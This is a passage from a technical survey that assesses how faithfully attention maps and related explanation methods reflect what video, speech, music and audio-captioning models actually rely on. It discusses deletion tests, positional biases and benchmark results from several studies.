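Suppose the ball is on the left of the table in frame 1 and on the right in frame 5. In the time step, the right-hand patch of frame 5 can attend only to the right-hand side of the earlier frames, where there was no ball. But the left-hand patch of frame 5, which contains bare table, can put a weight of 0.6 on the ball in frame 1. If the right-hand patch puts a weight of 0.3 on the left-hand patch in the space step, its combined weight on the earlier ball is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

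The spatial map for frame 5 would highlight an empty piece of table, which would look like a mistake even though the model was using that patch to retrieve the ball's earlier position. Attention rollout combines the spatial and temporal maps across all the layers, so it can trace the weight back to frame 1.

### From selected pictures to a first test

In the 2015 survey by Cho and colleagues, bars under the video frames show one weight per frame for each word of a description. The bars can suggest which frames contained the network's evidence for a word, but not where in the picture that evidence was.

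The 2021 papers on the video transformers TimeSformer and VidTr both included rollout maps covering space and time. Bertasius and colleagues concluded from their maps that TimeSformer learns to attend to the relevant regions. In their examples, the model focused on the hand when it was visible and only on the object when the hand was not. Zhang and colleagues showed a clip of someone catching a fish, which an older network had classified as sailing. The older network's map highlighted the water and the people sitting behind, while VidTr's highlighted where the action took place. Both papers showed only selected clips and did not measure how often the maps were right or whether the highlighted regions affected the model's answer.

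Another VidTr experiment offers slightly better evidence. Zhang and colleagues built a smaller version that, between layers, drops time steps whose temporal attention is spread evenly and keeps those whose attention is concentrated on a few frames. This version was 75.7% accurate on Kinetics-400, compared with 74.9% when they averaged neighbouring steps instead. The concentration of attention was therefore somewhat useful for choosing which steps to keep, but the gain was less than one percentage point, and the network had been trained with this rule.

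Wang and Liu (2024), in *STAA*, went further and tested the maps by masking parts of the video. STAA averages the attention weights from TimeSformer's last layer over the heads and produces a score and a heatmap for each frame. The raw heatmaps flickered from frame to frame and spread over the whole picture, so Wang and Liu kept only the weights at least one standard deviation above their frame's average and set the rest to zero.

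On 12,000 Kinetics-400 videos, the raw maps scored 0.190 for faithfulness and the thresholded maps scored 0.844. LIME scored 0.525, and SHAP, another general method that alters the input many times, scored 0.769. STAA took 0.16 seconds per clip, compared with 5.59 for SHAP and 46.83 for LIME.

The speed advantage is clear, but the faithfulness scores are hard to interpret. Wang and Liu write that a high score means masking the important parts changed the prediction a lot. Their printed formula gives the opposite result:

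$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f(x_i)-f(x_i\setminus s_i)\big|$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the normalised prediction for video $i$, and $s_i$ is the part that the map marks as important. If masking changes the predictions by an average of 0.9, the formula gives 0.1. If masking changes nothing, it gives a perfect score of 1. If the experiment used this formula, the thresholded maps may have scored well because they marked less of the video, so less of it was masked. Thresholding does not change the order of the remaining patches, so it is unlikely to have made the ranking so much more faithful.

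The comparison with LIME is also flawed because the LIME maps did not explain TimeSformer. Wang and Liu applied LIME to an image classifier that processed individual frames.

### Weight on the ends and edges of a video

Video language models process patches from sampled frames much as image models process patches from a single picture. Several studies have found that the video models put much of their attention on fixed places in the video.

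In *AdaTP*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which represents each of 32 frames as a 14 by 14 grid of patches. They averaged the attention from the text to each patch over all the videos in a large benchmark. In one early layer, the last 4 frames contained 86.8% of the patches in the top tenth by attention, although they make up only 12.5% of the video. In almost all layers, the first and last few frames got much more attention than the middle ones.

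The model also favoured certain places within the frame. In the same early layer, one cell near the lower left of the grid got 5.77 times the average attention. Relevant objects are very unlikely to gather in that one cell across a whole benchmark, so most of the extra attention must come from the model. Averaging over many videos can show that attention has a large fixed component, but it removes the differences between videos, so it can't show how much the rest of the attention follows the content.

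*HIPPO* (Lv, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern at the top and bottom edges of the frame in the much larger video-SALMONN2+ 72B. The patches nearest those edges make up about 20% of all patches, but between 44% and 57.8% of the 10% that receive the most attention, depending on the benchmark. Subtitles and scoreboards often appear near the edges, so some of this attention could be useful.

They therefore checked whether the most attended patches were enough to answer questions. A smaller model from the same family got all the patches, the tenth that the large model attended to most, or a random tenth. Using either tenth lowered accuracy. On MLVU, a benchmark of long videos, the random tenth did better than the one chosen by attention. Random patches are spread over the whole video, whereas the most attended ones may leave out entire scenes. The test also measures what the smaller model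 can use, which may differ from what the large model used.

AdaTP suggests that attention weights become more useful once their fixed patterns are reduced. It divides a video into segments of similar frames, keeps more patches from segments that match the question, and avoids keeping the same grid cell twice within a segment. Within each segment, it still selects patches by attention. With AdaTP, LLaVA-OneVision-7B averaged 59.5 on three benchmarks using 27.3% of the original computation, compared with 59.3 for the full model. FastV, which prunes by attention without these corrections, averaged 56.2 using 35.2% of the computation. Part of AdaTP's advantage comes from a separate text encoder that matches segments to the question, rather than from the attention weights.

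### Replacing the most attended frame with black

In *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (April 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that attention can follow position instead of content. They gave models 8 frames per video and added up the attention from the question to each frame, combining all the heads. They called the frame with the most attention the anchor frame. In Video-LLaVA, it received an average of 74.6% of the attention on the video.

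The anchor frame was in nearly the same position across videos. Liu and colleagues then replaced it with a black image and ran the model again. If the model had attended to the frame because of its content, the attention should have moved elsewhere. In both Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, attention mostly stayed on the same position. The result was the same with 16 frames.

This is much stronger than finding that attention is uneven, since the last frame of a video might be the most informative one. The black picture contained nothing that could help answer the question, but a heatmap from either model would still have highlighted it.

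Other models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-VL handles frames in pairs, so Liu and colleagues blacked out one pair after another from the start of the video. The model's anchor tended to be either the last pair or what they call the first meaningful one. Its attention can therefore respond to content at least enough to skip black frames, even if it favours the ends of the video. InternVL3.5-8B also favoured the beginning and end, but Liu and colleagues report only its ordinary distribution, without a black-frame test.

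They tested whether LLaVA-NeXT-Video needed its anchor frame to answer questions. They let the model encode every frame normally, then blocked attention to one frame in nearly all the language model's layers. The questions came from VideoHallucer, a benchmark that checks whether models describe things that are not in the video. Accuracy was 27.1% with no frame blocked. It rose to 29.3% when they blocked the anchor frame, but fell to 26.6% when they blocked a random frame and to 25.3% when they blocked frame 4.

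The anchor frame was therefore a poor guide to what helped the model answer correctly. It may still have influenced the answers, since removing something irrelevant should not have raised accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that it draws attention away from the other frames. The accuracy differences are only one or two percentage points, so this evidence is weaker than the black-frame result.

They also developed a method that spreads attention more evenly. It raises every frame's attention score by a shared amount and gives neglected frames an extra increase. The table shows each part's effect on Video-LLaVA for two groups of VideoHallucer questions.

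| Change to the attention scores | Attention on the anchor frame | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 21.3% |
| Shared increase only | 55.8% | 37.6% |
| Extra increase for neglected frames only | 49.0% | 28.6% |
| Both | 19.5% | 43.2% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better balance between frames. But the shared increase alone helped much more than the extra increase alone, even though it left the attention less balanced. The shared increase probably helps because it makes the model attend more to the whole video and less to the text. The method improves the model, but the table does not establish that the anchor frame caused most of the model's errors.

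### Subtracting what a blank video would get

Running a model on a video with no content should reveal any part of its attention that depends only on position. Du, Duan and colleagues used this idea in *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026). They asked models when an event happened, such as a man exercising beside a car, and compared the answers with the correct start and end times.

To find the heads that mattered to this task, they blocked the question's attention to the video in one head at a time, measured how much worse the model's answers became, and kept the five heads with the largest effect. They then averaged the question's attention over all the patches in each frame, giving more weight to words with concentrated attention, such as *exercising*, than to words such as *a*, whose attention was spread over the whole video.

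The resulting curve could still have a false peak at the beginning of the video. Du and colleagues therefore replaced every pixel with zero, asked the same question again, and computed a second curve in the same way. After smoothing both curves and making each sum to 1, they compared them frame by frame. If $a^+_j$ is the share of attention on frame $j$ in the real video and $a^-_j$ is its share in the blank one, the corrected score is

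$$s_j=\max\left(a^+_j\,\log\frac{a^+_j}{a^-_j},\;0\right)$$

Suppose a video has five frames and the event happens in frame 4.

| Frame | Real video | Blank video | Real ÷ blank | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |

On the original map, frame 1 has more than twice the weight of frame 4. But frame 1 would have even more weight in a blank video, so its ratio is below 1, the logarithm is negative, and the formula sets the score to 0. Frame 4 has 2.4 times its blank share, which gives 0.24 × log 2.4 = 0.21. Multiplying by the real share keeps tiny weights from dominating the result. A frame whose share rose from 0.0005 to 0.002 would have a ratio of 4 but a score of only 0.003.

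Du and colleagues plot one example. The curve for the real video has a peak at the correct interval and a tall peak at the start. The curve for the blank video has only the peak at the start, and the corrected curve has only the peak at the correct interval.

The correction brought modest gains in their wider tests. They used the curve to select part of the video and asked the model again about that part alone, unless its first answer already seemed reliable. They scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true intervals by the total time the two covered. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 59.4 to 60.4 without the blank-video correction and to 61.9 with it. The correction also added 0.9 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

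The choice of heads mattered more. When Du and colleagues used attention from all the heads, the score fell to 57.5, which is worse than not using attention. This helps reconcile their results with the black-frame experiment, which combined all the heads. An average over heads may mostly reflect position, while a few heads follow the content. The comparison is indirect because the black-frame tests used older models.

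The correction assumes that the model favours the same positions in a real video as in a blank one. If an event starts in frame 1 and continues in frame 4, attention to frame 4 may reduce frame 1's share below its level in the blank video, and the corrected curve will then not show the start of the event.

### Reading the question and writing the answer

The attention peak at the correct part of the video appears while the model processes the question. Du and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL began to write the times, attention in the same heads could move to another part of the video, and the model then gave the times of that part instead. In one example, the question was about someone organising wired earphones, which happened between 35 and 38 seconds. Attention from the question peaked there, but attention from the answer moved to a similar scene at about 58 to 64 seconds, and the model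 gave the times of the later scene.

Someone who drew only the first map would conclude that the model had found the right moment, but the second map better explains its answer. Both maps come from the same heads, so anyone presenting a map of a generated answer needs to state which tokens the attention came from.

To test whether this drift caused errors, they kept the video and question unchanged and steered the five heads' attention back to the selected interval while the model wrote its answer. The score rose from 59.4 to 60.9. The attention in these heads therefore affects the times the model gives, although most of its errors must also have other causes.

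Du and colleagues also report that when Qwen3-VL gave a badly wrong answer on this benchmark, the interval selected from the first map still contained nearly the whole event 98% of the time. But the interval was wide, covering an average of 57% of the video, so it would often contain a short event by chance, though not 98% of the time. When they used the interval as the answer, it scored 51.7, well below the 59.4 for the model's own answers.

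### Video models without attention

Some video models have no attention weights. VideoMamba, a state-space model, instead processes patches one after another and updates a running state, much like the recurrent layers in hybrid language models. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for tracing VideoMamba's classifications back to the patches.

If $b_s$ is what patch $s$ adds to the state and $a_s$ is the share of the old state that survives that step, then

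$$h_s=a_s\,h_{s-1}+b_s,\qquad h_{\text{end}}=\sum_s\big(a_{s+1}\,a_{s+2}\cdots a_{\text{end}}\big)\,b_s$$

Suppose three patches add 4, 2 and 1 to the state in turn, and each step keeps half of the old state. The final state is 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, so each patch contributes 1 despite adding different amounts. READ calculates these contributions for every layer and estimates how much each one raised or lowered the score of the predicted class. Its maps therefore have a sign and differ between classes, unlike attention maps. The contributions to the state are exact, but their effects on the class score are estimates because later layers transform the output of earlier ones.

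Position causes problems in video too. One of VideoMamba's two scans runs backwards through the video, so it reaches the first frame just before the point where the classifier reads the state. On 300 Kinetics-400 clips of 16 frames, the gradient method Layer-CAM ranked the first frame highest in 86.7% of clips. MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation for these models, did so in 67.0%, and READ in 28.0%, still well above the 6.2% expected by chance.

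READ reduces the preference partly by adjusting each frame's score for how much information could reach the classifier from that position, regardless of the frame's content. Like the blank-video correction, this could hide a real effect, because a model whose state fades may depend more on the frames it processed last. A map's preference for the first frame therefore doesn't prove that the map is wrong, and deletion tests are needed to check it.

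Trędowicz and colleagues ran those tests separately for time and space. The time test removes or restores whole frames in the order a map ranks them, and the space test does the same with regions of the picture. Each score below is the area under the curve when the highest-ranked parts are restored first, minus the area when they are removed first, so higher is better. COIN is a set of instructional videos.

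| Test and dataset | Random | Layer-CAM | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, Something-Something | −0.025 | 0.095 | 0.184 | 0.154 |
| Time, Kinetics | −0.024 | 0.049 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| Time, COIN | −0.018 | 0.063 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| Space, Something-Something | −0.031 | 0.281 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
| Space, Kinetics | −0.029 | 0.241 | 0.536 | 0.433 |
| Space, COIN | −0.032 | 0.209 | 0.564 | 0.467 |

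MambaLRP was better at finding the important regions on all three datasets. READ was better at finding the important frames on COIN and very slightly better on Kinetics, but worse on Something-Something, the dataset where timing matters most. MambaLRP came first on every dataset in a third test that combined space and time, so a single combined score would not have shown READ's advantage on COIN.

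COIN also has human labels for when each step of a task happens. For the model in the table, READ's highest-ranked frame fell within the labelled step in 53.3% of clips, compared with 47.3% for MambaLRP and 44.3% for a randomly chosen frame. Both methods did far better than chance at finding frames that affected the model's answer, but only a little better than chance at finding the step that people had marked.

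## Speech, music and other sound: comparing maps with time marks and removed audio

Many sound recordings come with marks for when each word or sound begins and ends, so researchers can check whether attention falls at the right moment. They can also silence part of a recording and run the model again to test whether it used that part. In speech recognition, attention maps can give accurate word times. They are less reliable for showing which parts of the audio the model used, and in captions of everyday sounds the usual maps miss almost everything.

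### From sound to heatmap

Most audio models start from a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. To make one, a program typically analyses a 25-millisecond window of sound, moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. Each step produces a frame, a column of 80 or 128 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands, so ten seconds of sound become about 1,000 frames.

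The model then downsamples the audio by merging neighbouring frames. One position covers 20 milliseconds in OpenAI's Whisper and 80 milliseconds in NVIDIA's Canary-1B. A 240-millisecond word therefore spans 12 positions in Whisper but only 3 in Canary, and no attention map can mark the word's edges more finely than one position.

Each position usually also combines all the frequency bands, so most audio attention maps show only time. If an alarm rings while a dog barks, the two sounds occupy the same positions even though they differ in frequency. A map that highlights those positions for the word *alarm* would look the same whether the model relied on the alarm or the bark.

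The Audio Spectrogram Transformer is an exception because its maps cover both time and frequency. It cuts the spectrogram into patches of 16 by 16 cells, as an image model cuts up a photograph. In *Interpreting Pretrained Speech Models for Automatic Speech Assessment of Voice Disorders*, Lau, Huntly and colleagues (2024) trained it to tell healthy speakers from patients by a single German phrase, then drew gradient-weighted rollout maps. Further training of the whole network raised its average recall from 72% to 82%. The maps often became more concentrated and their bright regions moved, but the researchers found no consistent pattern in the changes. The brightest regions were not always the loudest, and nobody can tell by looking whether a bright patch over part of a vowel marks a symptom.

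Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Listen to Interpret* that a highlighted spectrogram means less to ordinary users than a highlighted photograph. Few people can pick out a bark in a spectrogram the way they can pick out a dog in a photograph. Their method instead splits a recording into recurring frequency patterns, estimates how much each one contributed to the classifier's decision, and plays back the most important ones. A user can then hear whether the label "alarm" came from the sound of an alarm.

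### Word times from Whisper

Attention maps suit speech recognition because the words of a transcript come in the same order as the sounds. Whisper's decoder uses cross-attention to draw on the encoded audio, and as it generates the transcript, the weights in some heads move mostly forward through the recording. But *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), NVIDIA's report on two speech models, notes that the attention path can jump back and forth in time, which makes the timing imprecise.

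Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, looked for the heads that follow the speech best. Whisper medium has 384 cross-attention heads, 16 in each of 24 decoder layers, and most are of no use for timing. The researchers scored each head's map $A$, with output tokens as rows and audio positions as columns, by

$$s(A)=\sum_k\lVert A_{k,\cdot}\rVert_2+\sum_t\lVert A_{\cdot,t}\rVert_2$$

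The terms are the lengths of the rows and the columns. With two tokens and four audio positions, a head that puts all of each token's weight on a different position scores 4. The score falls to 3.41 if both tokens have all their weight on the same position, and to 2.41 if the head spreads its weight evenly. The formula gives higher scores to heads that concentrate their weight and attend to different audio for different tokens. It doesn't account for order, so a head that attended to the right positions in reverse would get the same score.

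Yeh and colleagues averaged the ten highest-scoring maps and imposed the order with dynamic time warping, an algorithm that finds the best forward-only path through a grid. In this simplified example, the network has to divide five positions between two words.

| Word | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| had | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

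If *she* ends after position 2, the path's total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7. The total is 1.5 if the word ends after position 1 and 1.6 if it ends after position 3, so the algorithm puts the boundary after position 2, which is 40 milliseconds into the recording.

Yeh and colleagues also changed the output tokens. Whisper normally writes in word pieces, which are often whole words, so "She had your dark suit" takes 5 tokens. After Whisper had transcribed a recording, they ran it again and fed it the same transcript letter by letter, which takes 22 tokens including spaces. Whisper had never been trained to write this way, but the new maps were sharper, probably because the vector for a whole word already mixes in much of its context, while a letter ties the map to a shorter stretch of sound.

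The table shows results on TIMIT, a set of recordings with hand-marked speech sounds. A predicted word end counts as correct if the word is right and the end falls within 50 or 100 milliseconds of the true end. F1 again accounts for both missed and false word boundaries.

| Method | F1 at 50 ms | F1 at 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 91.0 | 98.0 |
| Best head, characters | 90.4 | 96.3 |
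| Best head, word pieces | 76.0 | 93.4 |
| Ten filtered heads, characters | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| Average of upper layers, word pieces | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Gradients, word pieces | 63.2 | 86.6 |
| Whisper's fixed set of heads, word pieces | 41.2 | 67.1 |

Whisper's best head nearly matches the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program built for this job, but the researchers chose that head separately for each recording by comparing it with the true boundaries. Its score of 90.4 is therefore an upper limit on what the heads contain. A user without the true boundaries can get 80.7, which is still slightly better than the 79.9 scored by WhisperX, which adds a separately trained alignment model.

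With characters, the best head came from the same group of 20, out of 384, in 95% of recordings. But the head with the highest filter score was never the best and reached an F1 of only 35.2, so a sharp map can still have the wrong times. Using the top ten heads helps because most of them align even when one does not. Averaging all 384 lowers the score to 42.4.

Characters helped much less in Canary-1B, whose word pieces are already small. With the best head, F1 was 64.8 for word pieces and 63.8 for characters. The character score rose to 84.1 when Yeh and colleagues widened the tolerance to 100 milliseconds, which suggests that the model's 80-millisecond positions were the main obstacle.

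These are good tools for subtitles and for finding a word in a recording, but they are less useful for explaining how Whisper chose its words. The character maps come from a second run in which the transcript was already fixed, much as Garg and colleagues' translation head aligned a finished translation. The first run, which produced the transcript, had different attention weights.

### How much of the audio's effect attention captures

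In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) asked whether cross-attention shows which audio a model relies on. They studied an English speech recogniser they had trained and two larger models that transcribe and translate English and Italian.

For comparison, Papi and colleagues used a saliency method made for speech. It groups the cells of a spectrogram into small regions with similar energy, blanks out about half of them at random, and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token change when the earlier tokens stay fixed. After 20,000 repetitions, the regions whose removal tends to change the probabilities most get the highest scores. They then did the same with the encoder's output, blanking out its vectors instead of the sound.

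Comparing the two sets of scores gives an estimate of context mixing. Suppose the encoder has moved some of the information about *options* to the position of *the*. A large weight on that position would correctly show which vectors the decoder used but would point to the wrong part of the audio. If this happens often, attention should agree better with saliency for the encoder's vectors than with saliency for the spectrogram.

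Attention matched saliency more closely for the encoder's output than for the spectrogram. In the English model, attention averaged over all layers and heads had a correlation of 0.75 with saliency for the encoder's output, compared with 0.58 for the spectrogram. Across the models and tasks, the increase ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. Context mixing may not account for all of this increase, because the researchers had to collapse the spectrogram scores into a single value per position before comparing them with attention. It also leaves much of the disagreement between attention and saliency unexplained, since the match was far from perfect even for the encoder's output, which attention acts on directly.

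Papi and colleagues conclude that attention captures about 50% of input relevance and, at best, 52% to 75% of the relevance in the encoder's output. These figures are correlations written as percentages, so 50% does not mean that a map contains half of the explanation. A correlation is usually converted to a share by squaring it, which gives the part of the variation that a straight-line relation accounts for, here roughly 24% to 40% for the spectrogram and 27% to 56% for the encoder's output. It is safer to conclude that attention and relevance agree moderately and incompletely.

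The best way to combine heads also differed from the one that worked for timing. No single head in the English model had a correlation above 0.52 with the spectrogram scores, while the average over the last layer's heads reached 0.59. In Whisper, however, averaging all the heads made the word times very inaccurate. The studies used different models, but the contrast makes sense because a few heads can be enough to locate a word, while the prediction may depend on many others whose maps don't resemble an alignment.

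A deletion test on the English model supports the view that attention leaves a lot out. Papi and colleagues blanked out the highest-ranked parts of the audio in steps of 5% and measured how quickly transcription errors increased, so a higher score is better. Attention scored 41.2, saliency reduced to time alone scored 52.9, and the full saliency map, which includes frequency, scored 91.3. Most of the gap between attention and the full map therefore came from frequency information, which an ordinary attention map doesn't have. The important parts of the speech audio were mostly below 2,000 hertz, so a test using a map with frequencies can remove them without blanking out the rest of each frame.

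Attention's main advantage is speed. Transcribing the test recordings and saving the attention weights took a few minutes, whereas computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours for the English model and up to eight days for the largest model.

### Improving the speech map

Other saliency methods do worse than attention on speech. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of map on Whisper, using audiobooks, and on Canary-Qwen, a recogniser built on a language model, using recorded talks. The table gives the deletion test results, where lower scores are better.

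| Method | Whisper | Canary-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Masking stretches of time | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance method | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SaCo, gradient-weighted rollout | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Raw attention clearly beat LIME, but it beat the method that masks stretches of time by only 0.02, less than the 0.03 to 0.07 variation between runs and recordings. The researchers rescaled all the scores to a common range, which hides how far the model's confidence fell.

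LEAF-X, their own method, starts from the same attention weights and gives more influence to heads that concentrate on a few positions. For a head with entropy $H$ over $T$ positions, its multiplier is

$$w=\left(1-\frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau},\qquad H=-\sum_t a_t\log a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the weight on position $t$ and $\tau$ sets how strongly the method favours concentrated heads. With 100 positions and $\tau$ = 1, a head that puts everything on one position gets a multiplier of 1. One that divides its weight evenly among ten positions gets 0.5, and one that spreads it over all 100 gets 0. LEAF-X also multiplies the weights by the size of their gradients, combines the layers by rollout, and favours layers whose removal makes the token less probable.

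The step that favours concentrated heads mattered most. Without it, the score on Whisper rose from 0.45 to 0.57, almost the same as for raw attention. Without the gradients, the score was 0.50, and without the check on layers it was 0.48.

These results seem to contradict those of Papi and colleagues, whose saliency method beat attention even when it used time alone. But their method was designed for speech and ran 20,000 times per recording, while LIME and SHAP are general methods that often use large segments of audio. So whether saliency beats attention in speech depends a good deal on the saliency method.

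*Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (Yang, Liu and Lee, 2020) also found that the shape of a head's attention map is related to the head's importance. The study used models that had learned from unlabelled speech by filling in missing frames. It sorted their self-attention heads into three kinds: diagonal heads attend to nearby frames, vertical heads attend to the same few frames from every position, and global heads spread their weight widely.

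In some diagonal heads, the map formed blocks whose edges matched the borders between speech sounds. One hand-picked head located these borders better than standard acoustic features did, scoring 80.0 against their 76.7. Yang and colleagues then found that switching off 24 diagonal heads damaged the model's representations the most, while switching off global heads did the least harm and even improved recognition of speech sounds.

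Large weights were a less reliable sign of a head's importance. Removing heads in order of their largest attention weight hurt speaker recognition more than removing the most global heads first. Some heads with modest weights had learned to avoid certain sounds, such as silence, and this seemed to help the model identify the speaker. A reader might overlook these heads on a heatmap because they have no bright region.

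### Loud passages in quiet music

A music tagger assigns labels such as "piano", "techno" or "quiet" to a whole clip, so there is no transcript to compare its attention map with. In *Toward Interpretable Music Tagging with Self-Attention*, Won, Chun and Serra (2019) trained a small transformer to choose among 50 tags for clips of about four seconds. They added up the attention weights of all the heads in the last layer and plotted the sum under the spectrogram.

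For many clips, the map highlighted plausible passages. But in a clip the model had tagged "quiet", the map highlighted the loud part. Maps for "no vocals" and similar tags also favoured passages with more sound. Poor recognition of quiet music doesn't explain the "quiet" map, because the model scored 0.91 for that tag on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.7 for the tags that meant no vocals.

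Won and colleagues suggest that the model attends to the more informative parts of a clip. This is plausible, because the loudest passage limits how quiet a clip can be, and a model has to check wherever a voice might be before ruling one out. The attention map can't confirm this, because it is the same for all 50 tags and doesn't show whether a passage counts for or against a tag.

The researchers therefore made a separate map for each tag. They set the last layer's attention weight to 1 at one time step and 0 everywhere else, recorded the tag's score, and repeated this for each time step. To see how the maps differed, they joined two contrasting clips, such as a quiet one and a loud one, and ran the model on the combination. The map for "quiet" highlighted different passages from the map for "loud".

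A second paper by the same researchers, *Visualizing and Understanding Self-attention based Music Tagging* (2019), found that a brief silence in one recording produced a short peak for the tag "quiet". The contribution map differed from the attention map for both this tag and "no vocal". The paper concludes that attention can pinpoint where a model attends but not why it assigns a tag.

The tag maps are closer to an explanation because they measure an effect on a particular output. But they show what the model would output if its last layer used only a single moment, which never happens in normal use. By that layer, each position also contains information from the rest of the clip. Both papers rely on selected examples and do not test the maps by removing audio. The maps also have no frequency axis, so they can't show whether a tag depended on the bass or the melody.

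### Captions of everyday sounds

Audio language models can describe a recording in a sentence, such as "A dog barks while water flows". *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanation methods can find the sound behind each word. The paper's method, STAG, produces maps over time and frequency.

STAG scores how strongly each moment in a recording suggests a word by applying the idea of Token Activation Map to audio positions instead of image patches. To score frequencies, it removes one of ten frequency bands from the whole recording at a time and measures how far the word's probability falls. It then multiplies the time and frequency scores.

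Suppose removing a high band lowers the probability of *beep* from 0.8 to 0.3, while removing a low band changes nothing. The high band then scores 0.5 and the low band 0. If the time score is 4 at two seconds and 1 at five seconds, the high band gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 at two seconds and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 at five seconds. The low band gets 0 throughout. This method needs only ten extra runs of the model, but it assumes that a word depends on the same frequencies at every moment.

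Cascone and colleagues compared STAG with ten other methods on captions from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They reduced each map to a curve over time and kept the parts where the curve was high. The score is the time these parts overlapped with the marked sound, divided by the total time covered by either. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of the methods on four sets of recordings.

| Method | AudioTime | AudioGrounding | TACoS | AudioSet-Strong |
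|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.88 | 2.14 | 1.01 | 2.26 |
| Attention rollout | 3.32 | 6.17 | 3.41 | 6.78 |
| AttnLRP | 5.52 | 4.40 | 2.61 | 4.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.68 | 29.61 | 30.02 | 31.08 |
| Token Activation Map | 42.00 | 27.00 | 24.65 | 23.09 |
| STAG | 54.42 | 42.45 | 40.37 | 38.66 |

Raw attention did badly everywhere, but the scoring probably exaggerates its failure. An automatic threshold decides which part of each curve counts as bright. If a curve has one tall spike, only the spike may pass. For a sound that covers 100 positions, the spike might cover perhaps two of them, for a score of 2, even if both were in the right place. Results on another measure also suggest this. It checks how much of the map stays dark for words such as *the*, and raw attention scored 98 to 99 out of 100, as a nearly empty map would.

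STAG benefits from the opposite effect because it smooths its maps over time. In a separate comparison on AudioTime, adding the frequency bands to a version of Token Activation Map raised the overlap only from 40.6 to 41.4. Replacing that method's noise filter with smoothing raised it by more than nine points. The frequency axis may still help separate sounds that occur at the same time, but the recordings have no frequency marks to check this against.

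Cascone and colleagues also removed the regions that STAG had marked for 1,025 sounds in captions. In 44.6% of cases, the model's confidence in the words for the sound fell by at least half. When the model wrote a new caption, it left out the sound 59.5% of the time. On average, the probability of the words for the sound fell to about 40% of its earlier value, while the probability of words for other sounds in the same caption fell to about 57%.

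STAG's maps can therefore pick out the audio behind a particular word to some extent. The difference is moderate, though, and the deleted regions held 37.3% of the recording's energy on average. Removing that much sound could by itself change many captions. The comparison with other sounds in the caption helps to rule out this explanation, but a comparison with random regions of the same size would be a stronger test. The deletion test also did not include raw attention, whose low scores in the table concern only timing.

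### Why speech and sound captions give different results

Attention is easier to match to the audio in transcription than in captioning, because a recogniser must transcribe every word in order and most words depend on a short piece of audio. A caption can mention sounds in any order, and a word such as *crowd* may depend on ten seconds of noise. The speech maps also benefit from time warping, which can turn a few spikes into continuous spans, whereas the overlap test leaves them as spikes.

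The models also differ. All of Whisper's cross-attention weight must go to the audio, while a language model's attention is divided among the audio, the prompt and the text written so far. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that much of the weight in such models went to the first token and to the markers around the audio. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since raw attention did reasonably well in Canary-Qwen, which also uses a language model to produce its transcripts.

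The choice of heads probably matters more. Woo, Jeong and Chung (2026), in *When Sounds Turn Heads*, looked for heads whose attention moves to whichever sound a question names. They took recordings with two different sounds, A and B, and asked about each in turn. If $m(I_A\mid q_B)$ is the share of a head's audio attention that falls on sound A when the question is about B, the score is

$$\mathrm{QF}=\tfrac12\big[m(I_A\mid q_A)-m(I_A\mid q_B)+m(I_B\mid q_B)-m(I_B\mid q_A)\big]$$

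Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on a bark when the question is about the bark and 0.1 when it is about a siren. The head puts 0.4 on the siren when the question is about the siren and 0.2 when it is about the bark. The differences are 0.4 for the bark and 0.2 for the siren, and the score is their average, 0.3. A head that always attends to the loudest sound, regardless of the question, would score 0.

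Woo and colleagues selected the eight highest-scoring heads in each of five models. When they moved a sound to another place in an artificial mixture, the attention of these heads followed it far more than that of randomly chosen heads. Blocking these heads' attention to the sound also weakened the model's preference for the right time more than blocking random heads did. The video studies had similar evidence for a few heads, but this study had the added advantage of moving the sound itself.

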